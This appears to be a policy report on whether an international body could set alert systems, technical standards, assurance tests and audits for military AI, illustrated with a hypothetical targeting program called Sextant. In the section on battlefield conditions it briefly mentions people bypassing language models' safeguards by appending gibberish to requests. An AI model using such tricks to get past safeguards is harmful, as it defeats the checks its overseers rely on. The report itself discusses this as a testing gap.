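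3. The army grounds all drones running the same software until it finds the fault, and the neighbour watches for any that still fly.
4. Months later, the army gives the body an account without names or sensitive details, so that other states can look for the same fault.

The third step, grounding the drones, makes the warning more believable. Without it, a government could attack on purpose and blame the software, since apologising is easy. Grounding useful drones means giving up their use, and the neighbour can partly check by radar that they aren't flying.

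Governments may also fail to use an existing channel. India and Pakistan had a military hotline when an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, yet India took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly. Regular drills might help, because an officer who has practiced sending the form is less likely to wait for political approval.

Unlike the alert, the final report is meant to help all states avoid similar accidents. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports from A Coruña that participants hoped states might agree on a shared database of military AI incidents. States would probably contribute more if the body published patterns, such as errors after software updates, instead of individual cases that an enemy could trace to a weapon.

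### The US-China alert system

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes a consultant who thought other countries might follow the example. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other.

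The channel was also on the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before that meeting on 19 November, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

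Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails, but gives no details. The two governments have therefore agreed on the alert system in principle, but there is no public sign that it is working yet. It is unclear whether they would use it for an accident with a military drone, since Bessent has described it mainly in terms of advanced AI models.

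Even so, the proposal is encouraging because it suggests that governments that refuse limits may still want warnings. Trump opposed global AI rules at the same Shenzhen gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), yet his administration proposed the alert system. The two powers can exchange messages without an international body, but such a body could turn their form and definitions into a template for other rivals.

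### Cheap promises or a useful yardstick

Critics say that voluntary norms let states look responsible without changing what they do. Sweijs and Romansky call this "norm signalling", in which a government adopts a norm for its reputation or to get into certain discussions. It may also interpret the norm so broadly that nothing would violate it. They note that critics faulted both the first REAIM text and the Political Declaration for not defining responsible AI. The United States gave up little by endorsing its own declaration, because the Pentagon had been writing policies on AI and autonomy for a decade.

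One argument for such norms is that they give lawyers and officers a standard by which to judge their own forces. Suppose that Sextant's army wants to move the program from the desert to farmland without new tests. A legal adviser could point out that the minister has endorsed a text linking each system to the uses for which the army has tested it. The adviser cannot stop the deployment, but the commander now has to explain in writing why the army is ignoring its minister's promise. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) note that armed forces have long used guidelines without legal force to shape behaviour. The argument depends on the adviser knowing about the endorsement and having enough standing to use it.

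Both sides could be right about different countries. If the critics are right about a state, its orders, contracts and testing budgets should change little after it endorses a norm. If officials use the norm to judge decisions, internal memos should cite it and some decisions should change. For example, an army might delay a deployment or refuse to buy a system whose supplier will not share test results.

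A simple comparison of states that endorsed the norms with states that did not would be misleading, because careful states are more likely to endorse them. A better test would pair similar states that had no policy on military AI in early 2023, one that later endorsed the norms and one that did not. The United States is a poor test because its main policies came before the declaration. Smaller endorsers would be more informative, especially if they kept up their reviews after the American-led meetings stopped.

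Armies seldom publish the decisions that would show whether their reviews affect deployments. A body could ask each state how many deployments its reviewers examined in the past year and how many they delayed, changed or stopped. The state could answer without naming any system. It could also invent the numbers, but peer reviewers could ask to see a few of the files with the secret parts blacked out. If an army with dozens of AI programs reported year after year that its reviewers had never changed anything, its reviews would probably be a formality.

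## Could a body write technical standards for military AI?

An international body could write standards for how armies define, test and document military AI, and it could borrow much from what civilian committees have already published. Setting the thresholds for passing a test would be much harder, because how many wrong targets an army may accept is a political choice. The body should therefore start with shared test methods and let each state choose its own thresholds.

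### From a principle to a standard

States broadly agree on the principles. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), compares nine sets of principles issued between 2019 and 2025, and all but one call for reliability. But contractors need more specific requirements to build to, and Goussac and Boulanin want states to specify acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test procedures. They found that states are working these out separately, without a common vocabulary.

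Suppose states agree that a commander must exercise "adequate human judgement" over an AI system's recommendations. Five steps could turn this requirement into a standard for the targeting program Sextant.

| Step | What the standard might say | Type of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Define the terms | Judgement is adequate if commanders have the time, information and authority to reject a recommendation, and do reject most wrong ones | Political |
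| Choose a measurable property | The share of false targets that commanders reject, and the share of real launchers that they approve | Mostly technical |
| Set a test method | Twenty commanders each get 20 minutes for 40 simulated recommendations over farmland, of which 16 are irrigation trailers | Technical, apart from the terrain and time limit |
| Set a threshold | Commanders reject at least 90% of the trailers and approve at least 80% of the launchers | Political |
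| Revise | The army repeats the test after any change of recognition model or terrain, and the committee reviews the standard every two years | Technical, but states must agree who pays |

Measurement cannot settle the definition. Some governments may think a commander must understand why Sextant picked a target, and others that a careful look at the picture is enough. In January 2026 NATO's science organisation published a study of a similar phrase, "meaningful human control", and the trade outlet GovConExec reports that views on it still differ.

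The standard needs two measures because a commander who rejected every recommendation would catch every false target. An army could more easily log how long commanders spend on each recommendation, but a commander can look at a screen for two minutes and still approve a trailer as a target.

The test includes 16 trailers to match Sextant's error rate over farmland, so the 20 commanders see 320 in total. If they reject 288, their measured rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, or more if some commanders are much worse than others. The standard must say whether a measured 90% is enough, or whether the army must show that the true rate is very unlikely to be below 90%. States have to decide whether to demand the stricter rule, though statisticians can work out how much harder it is to meet.

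Setting the threshold is the most political step, because engineers can't determine how many mistaken strikes are worth accepting to prevent an attack on one's own troops. At a 90% threshold, a commander approves strikes on one or two of the 16 trailers, and at 50%, on eight. But if commanders need two minutes per recommendation to reach 90%, they can consider only ten of the forty in the time available. They would leave about 18 of the 24 real launchers unexamined, and some of those launchers might fire on the commanders' troops.

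Passing the test would not make Sextant lawful. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) argues that nobody can engineer compliance with the law of war into a system, because compliance also depends on who uses the system and where. Hitting a trailer beside a school is legally different from hitting one in an empty field. A commander would learn from the test result how often people miss Sextant's errors, but a lawyer would still have to consider the particular strike.

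### Who writes standards now

| Who | Main documents on AI | What they ask for | Is defence in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | 45 standards from their joint AI committee | Common terms, risk management, life-cycle processes, ways to measure performance | The committee's scope neither names nor excludes it |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | The 7000 series | Ways to build ethical concerns into a design, and levels of transparency | They are general standards, not written for defence |
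| NATO | Six principles, a toolkit and plans for a certification standard | Self-assessment against the principles | Yes, but use by member states is voluntary |
| Defence ministries | Directives, guidelines and contract terms | Varies by country | Yes, for their own forces and suppliers |

The joint ISO and IEC committee, SC 42, dates from 2017. ISO listed six published standards in December 2020. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, counted 20, and iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a standards seller's catalogue page, now gives 45. The committee's official scope, repeated in its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2026), is "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence".

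Many of these standards set procedures for an organisation to follow but no minimum level of performance for its systems. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks and keep improving how it manages them. Sextant's contractor could earn this certification while the program was wrong about four in ten of the targets it was most confident in over farmland.

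IEEE's standards also mostly cover design. IEEE 7000 sets out a process for turning ethical values into engineering requirements, and IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency that a tester can check. In 2024, an IEEE research group published a framework for human decision-making in defence systems, but it is guidance, not a standard.

NATO has gone furthest in writing standards specifically for armed forces. In October 2022 it set up a review board to turn its six principles into practical tools, including a certification standard. The *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* describes this as a "process standard", so it would cover how a project is run. Project leaders would assess their own compliance. NATO's own bodies would have to follow the standard, but member states could choose whether to follow it.

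The board planned to finish the standard by the end of 2023, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). It is unclear whether it met that deadline. The Pentagon helped to write a NATO version of its own responsible AI toolkit, but Breaking Defense, a trade outlet, reports that this version is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how demanding it is. The board's founding text includes an instruction to avoid "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance", which members could cite against any burdensome test.

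Defence ministries have the most direct power over contractors. Britain's 2024 directive covers every defence project that includes AI. In November 2025 its defence ministry began a trial of the AI Model Arena, a platform that compares models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Japan also published guidelines for AI-equipped defence systems in 2025. A contractor selling to both countries has to satisfy two sets of requirements, and a small state that buys the same product may have no requirements of its own.

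### Three possible routes

**Adapting civilian standards** would be quickest. Osonde Osoba proposes a minimal governance standard for defence that borrows from private companies, and suggests it could build a culture of accountability. China and Russia also take part in SC 42, so its vocabulary is less likely to look like a rival's. But civilian standards were not written for enemies who disguise launchers as trailers or commanders who have thirty seconds to decide. A body would have to add military test conditions, and SC 42 may not want to write them.

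**Extending alliance standards** would suit armies that fight together. In Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026), Major General Paul Lynch, who directs NATO's intelligence policy, imagines two allies whose AI models give a commander contradictory reports and no basis for choosing between them. Lynch wants allies to agree on standards for training and documenting models, and for confidence scores that commanders can rely on. He expects the next three years to determine whether NATO gets such standards before the technology overtakes them.

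NATO standards also spread beyond its members. Ukraine's defence ministry, for example, publishes a catalogue of NATO standards in force. Russia and China are unlikely to adopt them, at least openly. NATO's 2024 AI strategy calls for the alliance to use its "convening power to influence international norms and standards", and the Pentagon official in charge of the toolkit saw it partly as a way to promote American values. Russia could cite both as evidence that Western standards are meant to spread Western influence.

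**A universal body** would have the most legitimacy but face the hardest negotiations. The UN has written technical guidance for armed forces before. Its International Ammunition Technical Guidelines, published in 2011, explain how to store ammunition so that depots don't explode. They are voluntary and have three levels, so a poor state can begin with basic precautions and move up. States could agree on them fairly easily because an exploding depot mostly kills the owner's own people, and a state loses little if its neighbour stores shells more safely.

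Military AI is only partly like this. Both states gain if one's drones stop crossing the border by mistake, but a neighbour whose targeting program gets better at finding launchers is a more dangerous enemy. States are therefore more likely to agree on standards for documentation, retesting and fail-safe behaviour than on standards that help armies find targets.

A universal body could combine these routes by taking its terms and measures from SC 42, adding test methods for human supervision under time pressure, and leaving thresholds to states and alliances. States will hold structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, where they are due to discuss what they want from the process. They could ask there for a first draft of the standards without committing to use it.

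### What makes a voluntary standard matter

Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard until a buyer, partner or regulator requires it. Procurement is the most effective way to require it, because a contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove. Sextant's army, for example, could withhold part of the payment until the program passed the farmland test. The Pentagon's plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing and monitoring after delivery. Small buyers have less leverage, but a contractor would find it harder to refuse a test that thirty of them wanted.

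The pressure to buy quickly works against this. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026) describes a plan to bring new products into service within 24 months, and Britain wants digital programs delivered within three years. The NATO plan also includes "standards of approval" for new products, which could save time if countries accepted one another's tests. Ministries that see testing mainly as a delay are more likely to waive it.

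Armies that want their systems to work with an ally's have a selfish reason to comply with technical standards. An ally that trusts Sextant's inflated scores may bomb the wrong place, so it could refuse to use Sextant's reports until the army that runs Sextant had tested the scores by a common method. This pressure probably works better than an appeal to responsibility, but only between armies that share data.

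Governments could also make meeting a standard a condition of export licences, for example by requiring a test record for the buyer's terrain. They already vary export terms by partner. A 2007 treaty between Australia and the United States exempts specified defence goods from the usual licensing. But a licence condition would not apply to the exporter's own forces, and a buyer who dislikes it may find a less demanding seller.

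Insurance will probably matter least, because armed forces mostly bear their own losses and commercial policies commonly exclude war. It has been powerful in merchant shipping, where insurers generally expect an independent society to have certified a ship's hull and machinery. Contractors do have to worry about lawsuits, but since 1988 US courts have protected them from many claims over faulty military designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A contractor might therefore welcome a precise standard, though partly to protect itself from lawsuits.

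### UNIDIR's framework for industry

Companies' design choices strongly shape military AI, so UNIDIR is trying to write expectations for companies directly. It and the UN human rights office launched a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain at the REAIM summit in February 2026.

The launch only began the drafting. According to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the finished text will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners from several regions are meant to develop it together, drawing on international law and the UN's principles on business and human rights. UNIDIR reports that before the launch, the two UN offices held a closed meeting with companies at the summit, where participants discussed how customers might misuse military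 AI and where assurance falls short.

The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others asked not to be listed, and UNIDIR says that contributing implies no endorsement or binding commitment. These terms make it easier for cautious companies to join, but readers of the final text won't know who argued for which clause. The public list lacks the specialised makers of drones and targeting software whose practices the framework most needs to change.

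The framework looks more like a code of conduct than a technical standard. To follow it, Sextant's contractor might need to warn customers about terrain where nobody has tested the program, but others would probably have to set the test method. Campaigners doubt that companies will keep voluntary promises. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, written with the peace organisation PAX, concludes that companies have abandoned their own red lines. If that is right, the framework will matter mainly where ministries copy it into contracts.

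### Who gets to draft

Rich states and large companies can afford to send engineers to years of meetings, so they write most of the standards. SC 42's secretariat is at the American National Standards Institute, and in December 2020 the committee had 31 participating members, about a sixth as many as the UN. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act came from companies or consultancies.

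SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns of the same danger in talks on military AI. States insist that they alone make the decisions, but formal control is of little use if their officials cannot judge what a company's engineers tell them. Companies have gaps in expertise too. Bruun and Goussac found that the websites and job advertisements of firms such as Anduril, Palantir and Helsing hardly mention the law of war. This is weak evidence about the lawyers they employ, but a good reason not to let them define adequate human judgement.

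One reply is that ISO and IEC give each country one vote, as SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, points out. Votes can stop a powerful drafter. In 2018 a sister committee dropped two encryption methods designed by the US National Security Agency, after experts from several countries, including American allies, questioned the agency's motives. But voting can only remove bad text, and to write better text a state needs its own experts at the drafting meetings. A body for military AI should therefore pay for experts from poorer states to take part. It should also hold some of its trials in those states, because test terrain will otherwise tend to resemble places in richer ones, such as Nevada or Bavaria.

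### Changing models and public tests

ISO standards typically take about three years to write, and committees review them every five years. Sextant's contractor might replace its recognition model every few months, so a standard could be out of date before it is published. Civilian experience offers some support for this worry. The European Commission asked for standards under the AI Act by April 2025, and the committees had still not finished them at the end of that year.

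The problem is worst for standards that refer to a particular technology. The farmland test would work for almost any recognition model, because it measures what commanders do with the results. But the evidence that a system passed goes out of date, because developers regularly retrain AI systems after release, as Ema and colleagues note. The standard should therefore specify which changes invalidate an old result. The army may put off useful repairs if every update requires another test, but a rule that covers only "major" updates would lead the contractor to call most of its updates minor.

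A published test, like a released test record, may help an enemy choose a disguise, and contractors could tune their models to it. The body could reduce both problems by publishing the method and letting each army choose its own test images in secret, much as cryptographers publish an encryption method and keep the keys private. The list of test conditions would still show what armies worry about. The body could leave the most sensitive conditions to national annexes, but other states could not compare results from those parts.

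### When a weak standard is worse than none

A government could use an easy standard to defend a dangerous system. If Sextant killed a farmer's family, the army might reply that the program met international requirements, even if they covered only paperwork. Consensus makes easy standards more likely, since drafters can often agree only on what every member already does. A process standard like the one NATO planned carries this risk, because a project can follow every step and still produce a bad system.

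Without a common standard, though, the army would rely on the contractor's own claims, which are harder to challenge. A standard at least gives a journalist or a member of parliament something specific to ask about. Its drafters could limit misuse by requiring every claim of compliance to state the software version, the terrain and the measured error rates. The army would then have to write that its commanders, using version 4.2 of Sextant over farmland, had rejected 71% of false targets, rather than just that "Sextant complies". Others could judge whether that rate was good enough.

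## Could a body give assurance that military AI systems work as claimed?

A standard sets out what an army should test, but somebody still has to run the tests and judge the results. An international body could do some of this work, most usefully for states that buy systems they cannot test. It could also help rivals believe a few narrow claims, for example that a drone stays inside a set boundary. It could not honestly certify that a system will work in a war, because an enemy chooses many of the conditions.

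### Assurance for users and reassurance for rivals

Assurance can mean showing commanders that a system is reliable and lawful to use, or showing other states that it will not behave dangerously towards them. *Trust by Design?* similarly distinguishes trust in systems from trust between states, and argues that competition among the major powers has eroded both.

American policy is mostly about the commander. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, makes assurance one of four pillars of military and intelligence AI. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. It calls for an AI test range, if money is available, and for standard test methods that agencies will publish only "where appropriate".

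Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Biden administration sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing and pressed for shared international norms. The new policy brings testing in-house. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the same shift. Chinese officials can read the American definitions of reliability and robustness, but they may never see the test methods or results.

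Evidence that satisfies a commander may not reassure a neighbouring state, partly because an army will keep secret any record of where the targeting program Sextant fails. The two also care about different claims. Proof that Sextant finds most rocket launchers would alarm a neighbour that owns some. But both sides want to know that the army's drones stay inside their boundaries and that operators can call them back. A body should start with claims like these, because good results help both sides and reveal little. The army would still have to hide how the recall signal works, or an enemy might fake it.

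### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers in dangerous industries often set out their reasoning in an assurance case, which has three parts. For the army's drones, it might look like this:

- **Claim.** Over farmland, fewer than one flight in 1,000 crosses the boundary that the operators have set.
- **Argument.** The navigation software rejects any route that crosses the boundary, and a separate device turns the drone back if the software fails.
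- **Evidence.** Test flights, a legal review, monitoring in service and incident reports all bear on whether the claim is true.

The argument is easy to neglect, but it can reveal weaknesses that test results do not show. For example, if the software and the separate device both rely on satellite navigation, one jammer could defeat both.

Some claims are hard to state precisely enough to test. Wallin and Reddie call this the "specification problem". A boundary on a map has an agreed mathematical definition, but they note that goals such as fairness or compliance with international law do not.

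Each kind of evidence has gaps. Monitoring shows how a system behaves in real operations, but after bombing a suspected launcher, an army often never learns whether it was one. Incident reports can reveal failures that no tester thought of, but crews may not file them if they expect to be punished for doing so.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 covers the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. A state that buys a weapon therefore has to review it, even if the seller's government has already done so. The reviewers may find that international law forbids the weapon entirely or only in some circumstances. In the second case, the state should restrict its use.

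Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that the treaty does not require a standing committee. A single official, or a commander with a legal adviser, can carry out the review. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field could do this properly for AI, because reviewers have to understand how developers trained the system and what the test results mean. They may also need to question the company that built it.

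More than 170 states are parties to the protocol that contains Article 36, but *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist, reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Some states may conduct reviews without saying so, but Buchan concludes that many parties probably don't meet their obligation. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol but do carry out reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects a rule binding on all states.

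The talks on autonomous weapons have not clearly closed this gap. An early 2026 draft recommended legal reviews, testing and training but did not require them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that a few participants wanted them to be obligations.

A body could not review Sextant without seeing its file, but it could train reviewers and lend them engineers. In a small precedent, the Red Cross brought representatives of 13 countries to Australia for three days in late 2018 to compare how they review weapons.

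### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that the army's drones steer themselves, and engineers fly them n times without one crossing its boundary. If the true chance of a crossing is p on each flight, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

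p ≈ 3/n

If drones crossed the boundary on one in 1,000 flights or more, 3,000 flights in a row without a crossing would happen less than 5% of the time. The army therefore needs about 3,000 clean flights to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, which takes 300 days at ten flights a day. If one drone crosses the boundary during the test, the army needs about 4,700 flights in total.

Even with a system that passes this test, an army that makes 10,000 flights a year could expect up to ten crossings a year.

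The calculation also assumes the flights are independent. Suppose the engineers fly 30 routes 100 times each, and whether a drone strays depends almost entirely on the route. They have then run closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 10%.

### When the battlefield differs from the test range

The bound applies only to flights like those in the test. Suppose that all 3,000 took place with a clear satellite signal, but that in war the enemy jams the signal on one flight in five. The tests put no limit at all on failures under jamming. If drones stray on 5% of jammed flights and 0.1% of the others, the overall rate is

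0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

That is about eleven times the rate the army thought it had ruled out. The engineers could add jammed flights to the test, but an enemy would then have a reason to try another kind of interference. Wallin and Reddie give a civilian example of an input that developers had not anticipated, in which people bypassed language models' safeguards by adding what looked like gibberish to a request.

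Updates cause a similar problem. If the contractor replaces the navigation software every 90 days, each version makes only about 900 flights, so the best bound the army can reach from flights alone is one in 300. New versions may also come more often. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September, promotes reusing software to deliver new capabilities faster.

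Engineers can reuse evidence from an old version of a system for a new one if they can show that nothing relevant changed. This argument is sometimes right but risky. Boeing presented the 737 Max as a variant of an aircraft with a long record of service, and new flight-control software then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Simulation can supply millions of extra flights, but the bound then applies to the simulator, and somebody has to show that the simulator resembles the battlefield.

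### UNIDIR's procurement exercise

In its 2025 consultations, UNIDIR asked officials and outside experts which kinds of assurance they would want when buying military AI. Afina reports that participants played officials who had two months to buy three systems for a state in an escalating conflict. Ten flights a day for two months would give about 600 test flights, enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in 200.

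One system jammed enemy radio, infrared and radar signals. Another was a swarm of stealthy drones for tracking smuggled goods. The third was a decision-support upgrade to software that commanders use in battle, including for decisions to use force. For each system, participants voted for three of ten measures. Averaging the five regions equally gives these results:

| System | Most votes | Second | Third |
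|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic warfare | Supplier responsible for reliability throughout the system's life, 19% | Regular performance reviews, 16% | Regular legal reviews, 13% |
| Drone swarm | Supplier responsible for reliability, 20% | Regular performance reviews, 17% | Access to training data and test records, 15% |
| Decision support | Regular legal reviews, 17% | Supplier responsible for reliability, 14% | Tools for investigating incidents, 13% |

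Participants gave more weight to the law when software would advise on the use of force. But for decision support, the Asia-Pacific group's top choice was requiring suppliers to disclose new vulnerabilities, while the European and North American group's was tools for investigating incidents. The published figures for the European and North American group add up to 93%, so second and third place in the last row are uncertain.

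Independent review by a third party got only 5% of the votes for electronic warfare, 2% for the swarm and 7% for decision support. Participants saw that outside reviewers could supply missing expertise and public legitimacy, but worried about confidentiality. Some suggested vetting the reviewers or giving the job to another government agency or a parliamentary body. Europeans and North Americans were more open to outside review, giving it 16% of their votes for decision support.

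These votes are weak evidence of what governments would accept. Judging by the percentages, perhaps eight people voted on electronic warfare in Latin America, and participants may still value measures they left out of their top three. But the result should worry anyone planning an international certifier, because participants ranked outside review low even when their own state would choose the reviewer.

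Many participants also wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance, but admitted that their countries lacked the people and technology to do it. A body could help to fill this gap.

Participants from every region except Europe and North America then reviewed an incident in which the system worked as instructed but its use had unintended consequences, and a malfunction followed. They said they would suspend the system at once, start a forensic investigation, and talk to neighbouring states to restore trust. They also wanted contracts to settle who pays, because a buyer in a poorer country may have no effective way to sue a foreign supplier. A test report would help investigators see whether the army had used the system outside the tested conditions.

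### What a body could offer

| Service | What states would have to disclose | Who would gain confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Help for buyers | The system and the supplier's records, to the body's staff only | The buyer |
| Peer review of methods | Test procedures, without scores | Other states, a little |
| Accredited national laboratories | The laboratory's methods and its results on practice cases | Users, and rivals who trust the accreditation |
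| Shared test range | The system's visible behaviour, to the host and other users | Mainly the user |
| Certificates | Evidence on a particular version, including its limits | Users and other states |

**Helping buyers** would probably do the most good while disclosing the least. The body could lend a small defence ministry two or three engineers to write a test plan and check the supplier's results. The supplier might refuse to share training data, but the ministry could make access a condition of the sale. Because the ministry would own the report, no rival would learn from it. The body would need a rule against sending engineers from a country the buyer distrusts.

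States have already made a start on **peer review**. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), one working group under the US-led declaration on military AI dealt with assurance. The United States and Bahrain led the group, which covered the declaration's measures on well-defined uses, testing and safeguards. Although the United States has suspended the declaration, the other members could revive the group without sharing any test scores.

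**Accredited laboratories** have a good precedent in chemical weapons control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends laboratories practice samples, and only those that keep identifying the contents correctly may analyse real ones. Laboratories in China, Russia and the United States have qualified. A body for military AI could send each laboratory the same public image-recognition model with hidden faults, and accredit those that find them. This would show that the laboratories are competent, but a rival state might still suspect a national laboratory of lying about its own army's weapons.

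**A shared test range** would help states that lack varied terrain or jamming equipment. But observers could learn how a drone flies by filming it, so advanced armies would probably not test their newest systems there. The range would be more useful for testing commercial drones that many states already own.

**Certificates** demand the most evidence. About 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, but automatically only for fairly modest levels of scrutiny. A less intrusive option is to certify the institution instead of the product. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions for how they oversee civilian AI. A military version could certify that an army's testing office is independent and has the power to stop a deployment,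 without examining Sextant. Other states would then know that a competent office had examined the program, but they would not know the results.

### Building on existing standards bodies

In *Lawfare* in 2023, Wallin and Reddie proposed building assurance through bodies such as ISO. Their proposal depends on rivals sharing safety research while keeping capability research to themselves. They expect test methods to transfer between fields, because a neural network that analyses medical scans has much the same structure as one that analyses intelligence images. They would also add a way to report incidents, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's emergency system, which has more than 1,000 registered users in over 150 countries.

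Safety and capability are harder to separate in targeting. If testers in one army find that Sextant mistakes irrigation trailers for launchers, fixing the fault protects farmers and also makes the army better at destroying launchers. Governments will therefore share general testing methods more readily than the faults those methods uncover. CSIS sees a similar obstacle to its own proposal for international benchmarks, because states may hide systems that perform badly or decline to take part in order to protect their capabilities.

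Standards bodies also don't run tests, so someone would have to add laboratories, and since 2023 the United States has moved towards keeping its tests and methods to itself. The proposal is most promising for safeguards that each side wants the other to have, such as boundaries and recall signals.

### Certificates and false confidence

In September 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, a type of assurance case, appeared complete. In 2009 an official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors, and that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser had approved the safety case without examining it properly.

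A certificate based on sound work can also mislead. *Trust by Design?* cites reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each AI-recommended target, often only to confirm that the person was male. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how typical this was. But if commanders already trust recommendations that much, an international certificate may make them less careful.

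This could cancel out a real improvement. Suppose an update to Sextant cuts the false targets in a list of forty from 16 to 12, and the new version receives a certificate. If commanders then reject only half of the false targets, when they used to reject three-quarters, they will approve six mistaken strikes per list instead of four.

Refusing to certify anything would not solve the problem, because commanders would still have the contractor's advertising. A body could print the failure bound on each certificate, alongside the software version and test conditions. Before issuing any certificates, it could run a trial to measure their effect on users, giving all commanders the same recommendations but telling only half of them that Sextant was certified. If that half approved more strikes on trailers, the body would know that its certificate was doing harm.

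## Could a body audit how states develop and use military AI?

A body could probably use records and interviews with officials to audit whether states review and test their military AI as they have promised. Such an audit would catch careless governments more often than dishonest ones. Inspecting weapons or their use in war could reveal more, but armies would resist it, and inspectors have generally done best with things they could count or weigh.

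### Weapons, deployments and oversight

Inspectors auditing a **weapon** check whether one system meets a rule, such as a ban on drones that can fire without human approval. Inspectors auditing a **deployment** check how soldiers used a system, for example by reading the logs of the targeting program Sextant. Inspectors auditing **oversight** check whether the state has a working process for reviewing and testing its own AI.

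A state could pass one of these audits and fail another. An army with an excellent testing office may use Sextant in war before the office has finished testing it, and a commander may misuse a program that passed every test.

An audit of oversight requires a state to reveal the fewest secrets, because inspectors don't need to know how a drone finds its targets. Its findings also stay valid longer, because the army will probably keep the same testing office through many updates of Sextant. However, a good testing office is only indirect evidence that the weapons are good.

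### What any audit needs

Suppose states agreed to test every targeting program in each kind of terrain before using it there. To check this, a body would need six things:

1. **An agreed requirement.** States must define "test" and "terrain" closely enough that two inspectors would reach the same verdict.
2. **A declaration.** Each state lists its targeting programs and where it uses them.
3. **Access.** Inspectors can read the test files and question the people who wrote them.
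4. **Qualified inspectors.** They need to understand both machine learning and military testing, and the inspected state has to tolerate them. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*, the treaty's staff send each member the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors, and the member has 30 days to reply.
5. **A rule for doubt.** If a file is missing, inspectors must know whether to record a breach, no breach or an open question.
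6. **A consequence.** Something has to follow a bad finding, even if it is only publication.

States have not yet agreed on any of these for military AI, but they have for other technologies.

### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how fast a state could turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days and plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, so inspectors need to check the metal more often.

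The inspectors also need to know how much error to accept. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, advisers proposed figures in 1977 for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The IAEA accepted these figures as planning guidelines, not requirements.

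Inspectors can weigh 8 kg of plutonium, but an army can copy software such as Sextant onto a thousand machines without using up any material they could weigh. If autonomous firing is a setting on a drone, an operator could change it in seconds, and no schedule of visits would be frequent enough to detect the change. Many of the studies that Hatz reviewed reject copying the IAEA directly, partly because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material.

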